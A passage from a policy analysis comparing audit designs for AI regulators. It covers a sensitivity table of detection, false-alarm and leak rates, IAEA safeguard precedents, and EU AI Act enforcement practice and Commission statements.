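| Number to ask for | How well anyone is likely to know it | Where the result changes |
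|---|---|---|
| Base rate of violations | Poorly | At 1% or 10%, B beats C; above 2.25%, the authority acts under A |
| Detection and false-alarm rates of the fixed checks | Partly, from tests on models with planted violations and on clean ones | At a 10% false-alarm rate, belief after an alarm is only 15.5%, so pooling is unnecessary |
| Share of secret checks that leak | Roughly, once the authority has compared its files with press reports | Below 12.5%, B beats C; above 88%, the authority stops acting under B |
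| Share of leaks that reveal the reason | Poorly | Above 47%, B beats C |
| Belief at which customers leave | Poorly, unless the authority asks them | Below 7.3% or above 26.9%, B beats C |
| Loss to an exposed innocent party | Within a very wide range | Below 22 units, B beats C; below 35, the authority acts under A |
| Cost of a deep check | Well, after the first few | Above 2.4 units, or about €780,000, B beats C |
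| Share of violators that the deep check catches | Partly, from planted violations | Below 36%, the authority stops acting under B |

The base rate is especially hard to learn because an audit can miss violators. Random deep checks would eventually find some of them, but at a 0.2% rate the authority would need about 1,400 checks on parties without an alarm for a 95% chance of finding one. A regulator with twelve developers will never run that many. It should choose a design that performs tolerably across a range of base rates, which favors B over a 20% lottery in this example.

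Outcomes are easier to record, but authorities don't always share them. When Blackburne and colleagues obtained their data on SEC investigations, the agency declined to say what each one was about or how it had ended, so outsiders could count the investigations but not the false alarms.

*Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* recounts that in 1977 an advisory group recommended values to the IAEA for how much nuclear material mattered, how quickly inspectors should detect its loss, how likely they should be to detect it, and how often they could raise a false alarm. The agency accepted the values as provisional guidelines rather than requirements. An AI authority could publish similar targets before its first audit, but a target false-alarm rate of 5% would not show that the checks achieve it, so anyone judging the scheme would also need the measured rate.

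Judged against the checklist, the EU's scheme has safeguards but provides few numbers. The European Commission's procedural regulation includes some measures to limit leaks. Before appointing an outside evaluator, the Commission must check the evaluator's security arrangements and consider its contracts with any provider over at least the previous 12 months. An outside lawyer or expert who has seen the full file must tell the Commission if they join the provider or a competitor within three years of the investigation's end. But the regulation does not provide for random evaluations or require the Commission to report how often its suspicions prove wrong.

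In practice, the EU has pooled developers only at the lowest step. *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) reports that more than 30 companies received the first information requests. In November, a Commission spokesperson described further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about their safety incidents, according to a Rapporteur article summarized in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). Observers therefore knew which companies were questioned and why, much as they would under Design A.

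The Commission's own remarks can also increase the harm of a false alarm. When a journalist asked about OpenAI's agents on 11 September, a spokesman said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and added that the Commission could recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). The Commission had not opened proceedings, but a customer who heard these remarks could reasonably have started looking for another supplier.

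The Commission also faces pressure to escalate. An open letter described by Uuk urges EU leaders to follow up the information requests with the full range of steps, up to fines and removal from the market. It also notes that the strictest obligations depend on what providers declare about themselves, and calls on the EU to build the capacity to verify those claims. Without that capacity, the detection rate of the EU's first checks depends partly on whether violators report honestly.

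The AI Office could collect two of the missing numbers now by counting how many requests it has sent to individual providers because of something they did, and how many of those the press has reported. There may be too few cases to publish even a total safely, but an independent reviewer could still use the counts to estimate the leak rate.
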